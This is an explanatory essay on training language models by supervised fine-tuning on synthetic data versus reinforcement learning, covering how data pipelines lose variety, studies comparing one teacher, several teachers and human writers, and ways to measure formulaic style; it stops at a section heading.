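# Training Language Models on Synthetic Instructions or by Reinforcement Learning: Formulaic Style, Lost Variety and Limits on Quality

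## What supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each teach a model

A language model is a program that computes how likely each token in its vocabulary, a word or piece of a word, is to come next in a text. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text and then train it again to answer requests. In the second round, they can give the model finished answers to copy, which is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or let it write its own answers and score them, which is reinforcement learning (RL). The answers used for SFT now usually come from another language model. Critics say this makes models' prose uniform and artificial, and some want to replace the examples with RL.

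### From next-token probabilities to an assistant

Write $x$ for a prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ for an answer of $n$ tokens. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, set it out:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. To produce text, the program draws one token from the distribution, appends it and repeats. Training can affect a model's writing only by changing these probabilities.

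The sampling temperature $\tau$ adjusts the probabilities from which the program draws each token. The program raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, these stay the same at $\tau = 1$, become 0.94 and 0.06 at $\tau = 0.5$, and become 0.67 and 0.33 at $\tau = 2$. A user can therefore make the same model's output more or less varied without any training, so a comparison of two models' variety means little unless it controls for temperature.

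After its first round of training, a language model is called a base model, and it continues text even when a user wants a reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

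Post-training is all the training after the base model. OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe of 2022 began with about 10,000 examples, mostly human-written, and then used human preferences to build a reward for RL. The open Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 started with about a million examples, most of them synthetic, followed by about a million preference pairs and a small RL stage on some 10,000 prompts. Synthetic instruction data consists of requests paired with answers written by a language model, which often writes the requests too. The model that writes the answers is called the teacher, the model trained on them is called the student, and the procedure is a kind of distillation. Lambert judges that synthetic data has largely replaced human-written data at the SFT stage, because strong models now write better answers than most people can supply at scale, except on the hardest reasoning problems.

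### Copying examples token by token

SFT minimises the cross-entropy loss, which *RASFT* (2026), a paper on a modified form of SFT, states in its usual form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts and example answers. A token adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and 4.61 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. Pretraining uses the same loss. Apart from the data, the main difference in SFT is that developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to write answers and not user requests.

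The SFT loss rewards the model for matching the example answer, and it weights every token equally. If the example reads "Therefore, the moon's pull raises the tide," the loss gives "Therefore", a mannerism, as much weight as each word in "moon's pull", which contains the explanation. The blogger nrehiew makes this point in *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, using "therefore" and a mathematical operator. A different sentence that explained the tide equally well would get no credit, because the loss includes only the example answer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model, describes the update in every post-training method as an adjustment to each token's probability multiplied by a coefficient, which is always 1 for SFT.

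Tokens with equal coefficients can still produce updates of different sizes. *On-Policy Distillation*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that the student moves further towards a token the less likely it was to write that token itself. A verbal habit that the teacher has and the student lacks therefore tends to produce a large update.

When a teacher wrote the examples, a standard identity shows where the loss leads. Let $q$ be the teacher's distribution and $p$ the student's:

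$$H(q, p) = H(q) + D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The left side is the cross-entropy. $H(q)$ depends only on the teacher, and the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. The cross-entropy is therefore lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly, which is why *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) treats SFT as distillation from sampled tokens.

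SFT's loss does not favor narrow output, despite the method's reputation. The divergence in this direction grows very large when the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher writes. If a teacher opens its stories in five ways, the ideal student opens them in the same five ways and in the same proportions. Any narrowing therefore has to come from a teacher with a small range, a dataset with too few samples from the teacher, or a student that fits the data badly.

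Long answers bring another problem, known as exposure bias. In training, the student predicts each token from text written by the teacher, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Lambert relates this to a classical result on imitation learning. If a learner errs at a rate $\epsilon$ per step on the teacher's states, its total loss over $L$ steps can grow as $\epsilon L^2$. Correcting the learner on states it reached itself can reduce this to $\epsilon L$. Doubling an answer's length therefore quadruples the worst-case loss in the first case but only doubles it in the second. Lambert warns that for language models the result is only an analogy, not a guarantee, because they predict whole distributions, while the theorem counts right and wrong actions.

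### Scoring whole answers

Reinforcement learning replaces the example with a score $r(x,y)$:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The dataset now supplies only prompts. The model being trained generates the answer $y$, and each such sample is called a rollout. The second term is the KL penalty, which holds the model near a reference version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood when RL began. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the model within the range of text on which the reward is accurate, and it preserves variety by stopping the model from collapsing onto single high-scoring answers.

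The best solution to the penalised objective multiplies each answer's original probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6. With $\beta = 0.3$, the better one ends at 73 per cent, and with $\beta = 0.03$ it ends at 99.995 per cent. With no penalty, the optimum gives the second answer zero probability, even if its reward is only slightly lower. In theory, then, unpenalised reward training favours a single answer, while SFT trains the model to match the teacher's full spread of answers. Real runs stop well short of the optimum. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty, partly because their rewards were harder to exploit and partly to let the model explore further.

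In mathematics or programming the score can be a verifiable reward: the answer matches, or the tests pass. An essay permits no such check, so developers usually train a reward model on comparisons. Judges see two answers to one prompt and choose the better. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for such choices, assumes that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the gap between two hidden scores:

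$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible. The scores therefore summarise which answers these judges picked over which others. They don't measure quality on an absolute scale, since adding 10 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged.

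The model then needs a rule for turning scores into updates. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and computes an advantage for each:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose four answers receive rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. Their mean is 0.6 and their standard deviation is 0.212, so their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so the update makes each token of the best answer more likely and each token of the worst less likely. The two middle answers contribute nothing. GRPO also limits how much changing any token's probability can improve the objective in a single update. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question and a KL coefficient of 0.04.

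Because of the division by the standard deviation, rewards of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 produce exactly the same four advantages as the earlier example, so a reward model's slight preference within a group affects training as much as a clear one. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, which would shrink the outer advantages in this second case to ±0.01. Lambert sees a drawback in that too, because a hard problem that only one sample solves also has a low spread, and it may be the most useful one in the batch. If all the answers score alike, the model learns nothing from the reward under either version.

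Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model or new samples drawn during training. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse, measuring both against the reference model, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the KL-penalised objective and the Bradley-Terry formula above, so it is meant to reach the same solution as reinforcement learning on that objective.

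### Who wrote the text, and what the signal judges

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expresses SFT algebraically as a special case of RL in which the reward is zero unless the model produces the example word for word. The two differences that matter for the dispute over synthetic data are who wrote the text the model learns from and whether the training signal scores single tokens or the whole answer.

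| Method | Who wrote the text | What the signal judges |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | A person or a teacher model | Each token, by its match with the example |
| DPO in its usual form | A fixed dataset, often sampled from an earlier version of the model | One whole answer against another |
| RL with GRPO | The model itself, during training | The whole answer, against others in its group |
| On-policy distillation | The model itself, during training | Each token, by a teacher's probabilities |

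Researchers call learning from outside text off-policy and learning from the model's own current text on-policy. According to Zhao and colleagues, both are useful because outside text can show a model behaviour that it would not yet produce reliably, while its own text exposes the mistakes it actually makes. Thinking Machines compares SFT on a teacher's answers to watching a chess grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but occur in positions a novice seldom reaches. It compares RL to playing without a coach, where the only feedback is the result of the game. A model that wrongly answers 21 to a sum learns that the answer was wrong, but not which step failed.

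*DeepSeekMath* contains an experiment that nearly isolates the first difference. In one arm, the researchers sampled solutions from a frozen SFT model, kept the correct ones and trained on those. In the other, they did the same but sampled from the model as it changed during training. The two arms performed about equally early on, when their samples were still similar, but the second later did clearly better on two mathematics benchmarks. GRPO did better still. Unlike both of these methods, it penalises bad answers and weights good ones by how good they are. The model had 1.3 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, and the task was mathematics, where correctness is easy to check.

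nrehiew ran a comparison closer to style. The task was to repair a bug in a function and change nothing else, and the test used kinds of bug that were absent from training. The SFT model and the RL model solved about the same share of cases, 77.5 and 79.2 per cent. But the SFT model rewrote far more code than it had to, with a normalised edit distance of 0.450 against 0.063. nrehiew then used each of them as the teacher in on-policy distillation, and the two students came out almost equal, at 0.059 and 0.055. The student of the heavy-handed SFT teacher had not picked up its heavy hand. That suggests that the source of the text mattered more than the choice of teacher, though one coding task is thin support for any conclusion about prose.

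RL on a model's own text may not help it find new solutions. After RL, the 7-billion-parameter *DeepSeekMath* model more often reached the right answer by majority vote over several samples, but the share of problems for which at least one sample was right did not rise. Training had made the model more dependable at solutions it could already find, which is still valuable. *DeepSeekMath* notes that its simple sampling method and familiar questions may explain the result.

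### Four claims about synthetic examples

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a long-form writing model with reinforcement learning in *LongWriter-Zero* and criticized synthetic long-form data as "overly artificial and structurally monotonous". Their criticism contains four claims, which need separate tests because each concerns a different cause.

Training on synthetic examples is said to narrow the range of answers a student gives to the same prompt. The SFT loss does not favor a narrower range, so the narrowing would have to come from the teacher's text or from how developers collect it. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) describe lower diversity and creativity as a general effect of post-training. Comparing the student only with its base model therefore cannot show whether synthetic examples in particular are the cause. The fair comparison is with models trained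 on human-written examples or on rewards.

The claim that synthetic examples make structure and style formulaic is separate, since a model could write a hundred essays on a hundred different theses and still give each one the same headings and closing summary. Here the loss does offer a mechanism, because it counts the teacher's connectives and layout as fully as its ideas, and the same connectives and layout recur across examples. The model would learn good structure in the same way if the examples had it.

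*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of RL post-training, states without qualification that the student can be no better than its teacher, and adds that imitation "cannot reach anything you can only judge". The identity for cross-entropy supports this limit as long as the student trains on the teacher's raw output. If somebody first discards the teacher's poorer answers, the student's target is no longer the teacher's average performance, and the argument must be restated.

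The last claim is that examples give no signal for coherence across a long text. Each term of the SFT loss scores the prediction of one token, and no term measures whether page nine contradicts page two. But each prediction depends on all the preceding text, so a perfect copy of a coherent teacher would also be coherent. The claim must therefore concern imperfect students, whose small errors accumulate over thousands of tokens. It would also apply to examples written by people, so it is an objection to SFT itself rather than to synthetic data.

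Reward training is said to avoid all four problems, though the mathematics already gives some reason to doubt this. In its favor, the model learns from its own text, so it has no teacher's phrasing to absorb and no demonstrator whose ability limits its own, and the score covers the complete answer. But without a KL penalty, a model can maximize the objective by always giving the same highest-scoring answer to a prompt. A reward model also reflects the preferences of whoever made its comparisons. A single score for a 5,000-word report may reflect a failed argument, but it doesn't show which paragraph the argument failed in.

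## How synthetic instruction data is made and where variety is lost

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a student model to match the distribution of text in its examples, so uniform examples tend to produce a student with uniform outputs. Developers make those examples by collecting requests, having a model answer them and discarding some of the results. Most published recipes deliberately vary the requests, but hardly any check whether the answers vary.

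### Growing requests from a few seeds

The original GPT-3, a base model, mostly responded to requests with irrelevant or repetitive text. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 itself to generate training data to fix this. They and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks. A program then drew eight requests, six from the seeds and two that GPT-3 had generated earlier, and put them in a numbered list for GPT-3 to continue. The program used another prompt, with worked examples, to get GPT-3 to answer each new request. It then filtered the results, added the rest to the pool of tasks and repeated the process.

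This produced 52,445 requests. One of the researchers reviewed a sample of 200 and judged 92 per cent of the requests valid but only 58 per cent of the answers acceptable. Training on the data still raised GPT-3's score on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an OpenAI model trained on human-written answers.

The seed tasks limit variety. Each one appeared in about one prompt in 29, from the first cycle to the last, so 175 tasks from one laboratory kept influencing what GPT-3 wrote. To counter this, the program rejected any new request with a ROUGE-L score of 0.7 or more against an existing one. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even with other words in between, and compares its length with theirs. It can therefore miss a repeated idea that is worded differently. "Write a poem about rain" scores 0.73 against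 "Write a poem about the sea" and is rejected. "Compose verse on the ocean" scores only 0.18 against the same request and is accepted, although it asks for nearly the same poem. The filter also doesn't compare answers.

Wang and colleagues found one case of narrow output. When GPT-3 made up examples for a grammar-checking task, it usually wrote sentences without mistakes. They solved this by picking the label first and then having GPT-3 write a sentence to fit it.

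*Alpaca* (2023), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, built on the method by using a separate teacher model. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated 52,000 examples, and the Stanford group fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on them. Both models are long obsolete, but parts of the recipe are still used. *REFINE-AF* (2025) started from the same 175 seeds, and *SeRL* (2025) kept the overlap threshold of 0.7.

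### Rewriting requests, or having the model invent them

*WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, a way of making existing requests harder. ChatGPT rewrote Alpaca's 52,000 requests over four rounds, each time with one of six prompts picked at random. Five of the prompts make a request more demanding, for instance by adding a constraint or requiring more reasoning steps. The sixth asks for a new, rarer request in the same domain. The process produced 250,000 requests.

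Only the sixth prompt changes the subject. If every rewrite succeeds, a request has a 48 per cent chance of going through all four rounds without a change of subject, so the dataset gains difficulty faster than it gains topics. ChatGPT also wrote all the answers and judged whether each rewrite had added anything. A further rule discarded a rewrite if ChatGPT's answer was under 80 words and contained "sorry", which removes requests that ChatGPT had difficulty answering. Still, annotators preferred the model trained on this data to Vicuna, which was trained on the same number of real conversations. Its win rate was 12.4 percentage points higher than Vicuna's on the researchers' own test set and 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's test set. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) later objected that hand-written rewriting rules do not suit every domain, since a requirement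 about a program's running time makes no sense in a chat. In its method, a model lists possible complications for each request and then chooses among them.

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses no seeds. Chat models are trained on conversations in which a special marker opens the user's turn. Given only that marker, the model writes a plausible user request. A program then submits the request in the normal way and records the answer. Llama 3 8B produced three million examples this way at $0.12 per thousand, and Llama 3 70B produced one million at $1.10 per thousand.

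The mix of requests now depends on which user requests the model has learned to predict. More than half sought information, and few involved mathematics or reasoning. This shortage weakened the student model's mathematics. It scored 47.9 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 71.7 for Meta's own chat model. When Xu and colleagues added 150,000 examples of mathematics, code and reasoning, the score rose to 63.1.

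Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned the same base model, Llama 3 8B, on a range of public datasets and had a GPT model compare the students' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. After a correction for length, the student trained on filtered data from Llama 3 8B won 22.7 per cent of the comparisons. A student trained on Self-Instruct data from the same teacher won 7.2 per cent, though it had a third as many examples. The method used to obtain requests evidently matters a great deal. But a win rate measures only how often the judge prefers a student's answers, and a student could win often while giving the same kind of answer every time.

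Developers can also take requests from real users. The ShareGPT and WildChat collections hold people's conversations with ChatGPT. Of the ready-made datasets in the comparison, WildChat produced the best student model, which scored 14.6 per cent. Xu and colleagues class both collections as human-written, but the many thousands of users wrote only the requests, and the answers came from one family of models.

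### One teacher, sampled cautiously

A teacher's habits get stronger on the way into a dataset if the developer samples at a low temperature. Suppose a teacher opens 90 per cent of its stories with "It", as in "It was raining", and 10 per cent with a quotation mark. At a temperature of 0.6, the share of stories that open with "It" becomes

$$\frac{0.9^{1/0.6}}{0.9^{1/0.6} + 0.1^{1/0.6}} = \frac{0.839}{0.839 + 0.022} = 0.975$$

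The dataset therefore has the same opening in 97.5 per cent of its stories, and the SFT loss trains the student to match that share. If a user then also samples from the student at temperature 0.6, the share rises to 99.8 per cent. Openings that were already rare become rarer by the largest factor. If the teacher's other 10 per cent were split evenly among ten openings, each would fall from 100 stories in 10,000 to about five or six.

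A setting called top-p can do the same at a temperature of 1. It keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their probabilities reach a set total. If the total is 0.9, the "It" opening reaches it alone, so every other opening is dropped. *WizardLM* used a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. Wang and colleagues generated their answers at a temperature of 0, which always takes the most probable token. Cautious settings suit a question with one right answer, but for a story they discard good alternatives.

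### Human texts with requests written afterwards

Instruction backtranslation starts from a text that somebody has already written and generates a request that the text could answer, so the teacher does not write the answer. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023) trained a model on human-written pairs to predict the request from the answer, then ran it on passages from web pages.

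Pham, Sun and Iyyer (2024), in *Suri*, applied the idea to long texts. They took about 20,000 texts, split equally between fan fiction, published books and web pages, and cut them to between 2,048 and 5,024 words. GPT-4 Turbo read each text and wrote a request with a main goal and about ten constraints on content or style. Three annotators checked 30 pairs and found that the texts fully satisfied about 87 per cent of the constraints.

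After SFT, the answers of the student, Mistral 7B Instruct, grew from about 1,100 tokens to about 4,800. Pham and colleagues report that its texts were often incoherent and failed to meet constraints towards the end. The training examples were human prose, so this supports the view that weak long-range structure is a problem with SFT in general, not only with synthetic answers. Cutting the training texts into excerpts may have contributed, because an excerpt from a novel does not show the student how to end one.

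Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongWriter*, got worse results with this method. They collected 6,000 web texts of 2,000 to 32,000 words, had a model write a request for each, and added the pairs to an ordinary SFT dataset. The student was no better at reaching a requested length than one trained without long examples, and it scored lower on quality, at 70.0 against 77.1. Bai and colleagues blame requests that did not resemble those of real users and messy web formatting, which adds variety to the data but only as noise.

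### Planning an outline and writing it paragraph by paragraph

Bai and colleagues turned to a synthetic method because they had found that eight models, open and proprietary, all stopped at around 2,000 words, even when the prompt asked for 10,000. To find the cause, they trained one base model on three versions of an SFT dataset, with answers of at most 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words. The resulting models' longest outputs were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words, respectively. This is unusually direct evidence that a model takes on the limits of its training examples.

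Because no teacher model would write a long answer in a single response, Bai and colleagues built a procedure called AgentWrite. GPT-4o first splits the request into paragraphs and gives each a main point and a length of 200 to 1,000 words. It then writes the paragraphs one at a time, each from a prompt containing the request, the plan and everything written so far, and adds a small subtitle if needed. AgentWrite then joins the paragraphs. The researchers ran it on 6,000 real user requests that called for long answers.

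The procedure itself pushes texts towards the same structure. GPT-4o plans each text before writing it, and no later step can change the plan, so an idea that emerges during writing cannot alter the argument that follows. Each paragraph is assigned a point and a word count, which favours self-contained blocks over a line of thought that develops across the text. A ghost story and a market report go through the same two prompts. Because GPT-4o writes each block in a separate call, any habit it has when writing short pieces can recur in every block. If it ends 30 per cent of its short pieces with a summary, a ten-block text would contain three summaries on average, and 97 per cent of such texts would contain at least one.

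Bai and colleagues noticed this in their own data, where texts sometimes restated earlier paragraphs and often included summaries. On their benchmark, AgentWrite raised GPT-4o's scores for breadth and depth by 5 per cent and lowered those for coherence and clarity by 2 per cent. When GPT-4o wrote the paragraphs in parallel, without seeing the earlier ones, coherence fell by 6 per cent. Bai and colleagues did not measure how similar the texts' structures were, so the case for uniformity rests on the procedure and their remarks about repetition and summaries.

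As intended, a nine-billion-parameter student trained on the dataset wrote more than 10,000 words in a single answer, and its overall quality score rose from 77.1 to 82.3. However, GPT-4o both wrote the training examples and gave the scores. Yushi Bai later co-wrote *LongWriter-Zero*, so that paper's complaint about monotonous synthetic data is partly self-criticism. Other researchers kept the planning step in *Lost-in-the-Middle in Long-Text Generation* (2025), where the plan again gives every step its own requirements and expected length, and the lengths should add up exactly to the user's target.

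### What open pipelines use now

Few developers would follow any of these recipes as published, but they still use the parts. Lambert describes current pipelines in which models write new prompts from seeds, modify existing prompts, answer them and filter the answers. The datasets have also grown, from 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens in Alpaca to about a million prompts and 500 million tokens in Tülu 3, and 1.2 million prompts and 10 billion tokens in OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset from 2025. The average example grew from about 190 tokens in Alpaca to more than 8,000 in OpenThoughts 3, so most of what a student model now copies from a reasoning dataset is the teacher's long reasoning.

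Developers also use more than one teacher. Olmo 3 Think, an open reasoning model, learned from the answers of two. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro use multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ and several teachers assess each token:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_\theta} \sum_t \sum_k w_k(x)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{T_k}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

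Here $\pi_{T_k}$ is teacher $k$, and $w_k(x)$ is its weight for prompt $x$. The teachers are often specialists, such as one for mathematics and another for code. If a single teacher gets all the weight on requests for essays, the other teachers add no variety to the essays.

The KL divergence is also taken in the opposite direction from SFT. Suppose a teacher opens half its stories one way and half another, and the student always uses the first opening. The SFT loss would be infinite, but here the divergence is only 0.69, because the student never writes anything the teacher would not. A perfect copy of the teacher has the lowest loss either way, but here an imperfect student can drop some of the teacher's range with only a small increase in loss.

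Model collapse is the narrowing that sets in when models train repeatedly on their own output. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert calls it "an outdated worry", arguing that developers avoid it by mixing in human data, using diverse teachers, removing duplicates and filtering for quality. But the evidence he cites concerns severe degradation, and a student model could avoid that and still write every essay to the same plan.

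### One teacher, four teachers or human writers

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, compared human and synthetic answers to the same questions. They started with Dolly-15K, a collection of about 15,000 questions with human-written answers, and set a tenth aside for testing. For the one-teacher dataset, a Llama 3.1 model answered all the remaining questions. For the four-teacher dataset, they randomly split those questions into four equal parts and gave each to a different model, one of which was Llama. They built both datasets with small, medium and large teachers, using twelve models in all, at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9.

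The human answers averaged 79 tokens. The models' averages ran from 165 for Falcon 3 10B to 308 for DeepSeek-V3.

Schaffelder and Gatt measured variety of wording with Self-BLEU. BLEU measures how much the short word sequences in one text, here one to three words long, also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU takes the references from the same body of text, so a high value means repetition. They subtracted it from 1 and multiplied the result by 100 to get a diversity score. Within single answers, the human writers scored 89.2 and the twelve models averaged 81.5, with Llama 3.1 8B lowest at 75.8. The paper's running text gives the models' mean as 79.6. Length probably explains part of the gap, since longer answers leave more room for repetition.

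They also fitted Heaps' law, which describes how the number of different words $V$ grows with the length of a text in tokens, $n$:

$$V(n) = K n^{\beta}$$

A higher $\beta$ means that new words keep appearing for longer. The human answers had a $\beta$ of 0.618, and the models ranged from 0.531 to 0.576. The fitted values give about 64,000 different words in a million tokens of human answers and about 46,000 in a million tokens from GPT-4o. The comparison is again not quite fair, because a million tokens hold some 12,700 human answers but only 4,600 of GPT-4o's, so the human text covers nearly three times as many questions. The two kinds of text differed little in variety of meaning. The average distance between sentences, measured on numerical representations of their content, was 0.971 for people and 0.951 for models.

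Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text:

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Llama 3.1 8B's median perplexity was 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on those of the other small models and 7.04 on the human answers, so by this measure the other models' prose was much closer to its own than human prose was.

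Schaffelder and Gatt then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 70B models that could already follow instructions on each kind of data. In each table cell, the first number is for the 8B student with small teachers, and the second is for the 70B student with medium-sized teachers.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | One teacher | Four teachers | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's perplexity on the student's answers | 1.30 / 1.20 | 1.26 / 1.15 | 1.38 / 1.26 | 2.68 / 2.41 |
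| Student's perplexity on human answers | 8.33 / 5.94 | 11.04 / 5.86 | 6.88 / 4.42 | 4.34 / 3.68 |
| Diversity within an answer | 75.1 / 78.1 | 73.1 / 75.8 | 75.5 / 77.4 | 76.6 / 80.6 |
| Diversity across answers | 55.1 / 58.4 | 53.7 / 55.1 | 53.0 / 58.9 | 52.1 / 61.5 |
| Self-preference | 0.258 / 0.238 | 0.193 / 0.179 | 0.159 / 0.126 | −0.013 / 0.060 |

The second row shows the clearest result. Students of four teachers predicted human writing better than students of one, at both model sizes. The 8B model trained on its own answers predicted human writing worse than it had before any fine-tuning. Training on human text helped most, as expected, since the test used human text from the same collection.

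In the first row, a higher perplexity means that the original Llama assigns lower probability to the student's answers. It doesn't measure how much the answers differ from one another, so a student that wrote every answer in the same un-Llama-like way would also score high.

Diversity across answers is closer to what critics complain about, and the results for it are mixed. The 70B student scored higher with four teachers than with one, and four large teachers brought its score to 61.7, level with training on human text. The 8B student scored slightly lower with four teachers than with one, and lowest with human text. Schaffelder and Gatt computed these scores from samples of 100 answers, so small differences may mean little. The samples also covered many different questions, so they don't test whether a student gives a wider range of answers to the same question after learning from several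 teachers.

The comparison is also confounded because the single teacher was always a Llama model, closely related to its students. A run with Gemma or Falcon as the only teacher would help to separate the effect of the number of teachers from that of their unfamiliarity to the student. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of diversity from the general effect of mixing different kinds of answers.

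The last row matters for filtering. The teacher models summarised 100 news articles that already had human-written summaries. The Llama students then chose between pairs of these human and machine summaries, seeing each pair in both orders. Self-preference is the average score a judge gave the original Llama's summaries minus the average it gave the others, so zero means no preference. Fine-tuning reduced self-preference, and fine-tuning on human text reduced it most, though a student that has moved away from the original Llama is no longer really judging its own work. The 70B model also preferred machine-written summaries to human ones, by 0.620 before fine-tuning and by 0.608 after learning from four medium-sized teachers. A developer who used such a judge to clean a mixed dataset would tend to throw out the human answers.

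### A checklist for a varied dataset

- Take requests from real users where possible. WildChat made the best student of the ready-made datasets that Xu and colleagues tested. If the requests have to grow from seeds, replace the seeds along the way, as *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) does on the basis of training logs.
- Look for duplicates by meaning as well as by wording. ROUGE-L passes a paraphrase, so Xu and colleagues instead compared numerical representations of the requests and removed those too close to a neighbour. Nothing prevents a developer from doing the same with the answers.
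- Use several teachers and assign them at random, so that each kind of request gets answers from all of them. The support for this is good as regards keeping a student close to human writing, and mixed as regards variety across answers.
- Include human-written answers, but check them first. They did most to bring Schaffelder and Gatt's students closer to human prose, while unpolished web texts lowered the quality of Bai and colleagues' student.
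- For open-ended writing, sample at a temperature near 1 without a tight top-p, and count the openings in the result. The reason is arithmetic: at 0.6, a 90 per cent habit becomes a 97.5 per cent habit.
- Decide on features before generating the text. Wang and colleagues got ungrammatical sentences by fixing the label first. A developer could fix the opening, the form or the order of an essay in the same way, although none of these experiments tried it.
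- Build long texts by more than one procedure, and leave room to revise the plan. The evidence is indirect, and consists of the repetitions and summaries that Bai and colleagues found in AgentWrite's output.
- Cover the full range of lengths that the student should produce. In Bai and colleagues' controlled test, the longest examples set the limit.
- Choose a judge from a different model family than the teachers, and compare the data before and after filtering. Llama's preference for its own summaries is the reason for the first precaution, and its preference for machine-written text in general is the reason for the second. Keeping only the best of several answers calls for the same check.
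- Generate several answers to each of a few hundred prompts and measure how much they differ, first from the teacher and then from the student. Varied requests can hide uniform answers, and a score averaged over different questions won't reveal them.

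## How to recognise formulaic structure and artificial style

A single answer rarely looks formulaic. An essay that opens with a question and closes with a summary seems ordinary until forty out of fifty answers do the same. A developer therefore has to count how often such patterns occur across many answers and compare the counts with human writing of the same kind. Models can repeat words, sentence patterns, document layouts or ideas, and a model that varies one of these may still repeat another.

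### Overused words and phrases

Suppose one story contains "Mara's breath hitched as the lantern flickered" and another contains "Tom's breath hitched as the screen flickered". Neither sentence is a fault in itself. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, measure overuse by dividing a pattern's frequency in a model's text by its frequency in human text:

$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{LLM}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

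The researchers generated 2,000 pieces per model from creative-writing prompts posted on Reddit. For single words, they took human rates from wordfreq, a general word-frequency library. For phrases of two or three words, they used Reddit stories and old books from Project Gutenberg, removing function words such as "the" before counting. Google's Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as the human baseline, and the phrase that reduces to "heart hammered ribs" 1,192 times as often. The researchers listed the 120 most over-represented words for each of 67 models, and "flickered" was on 98.5 per cent of the lists.

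The largest ratios can be misleading. People almost never write "Elara", so even modest use by a model produces a very large ratio. The general word list is also a poor match for fiction. "Muttered" and "nodded" were on more than 70 per cent of the lists, but novelists use them more than journalists do. The phrase ratios are fairer because they compare stories mostly with stories.

Plain phrases can be overused too. A reader would hardly notice "one of the most" in one essay, but *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counted it 2,787 times in its larger collection of model text and 870 times in the human collection.

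### Repeated sentence patterns

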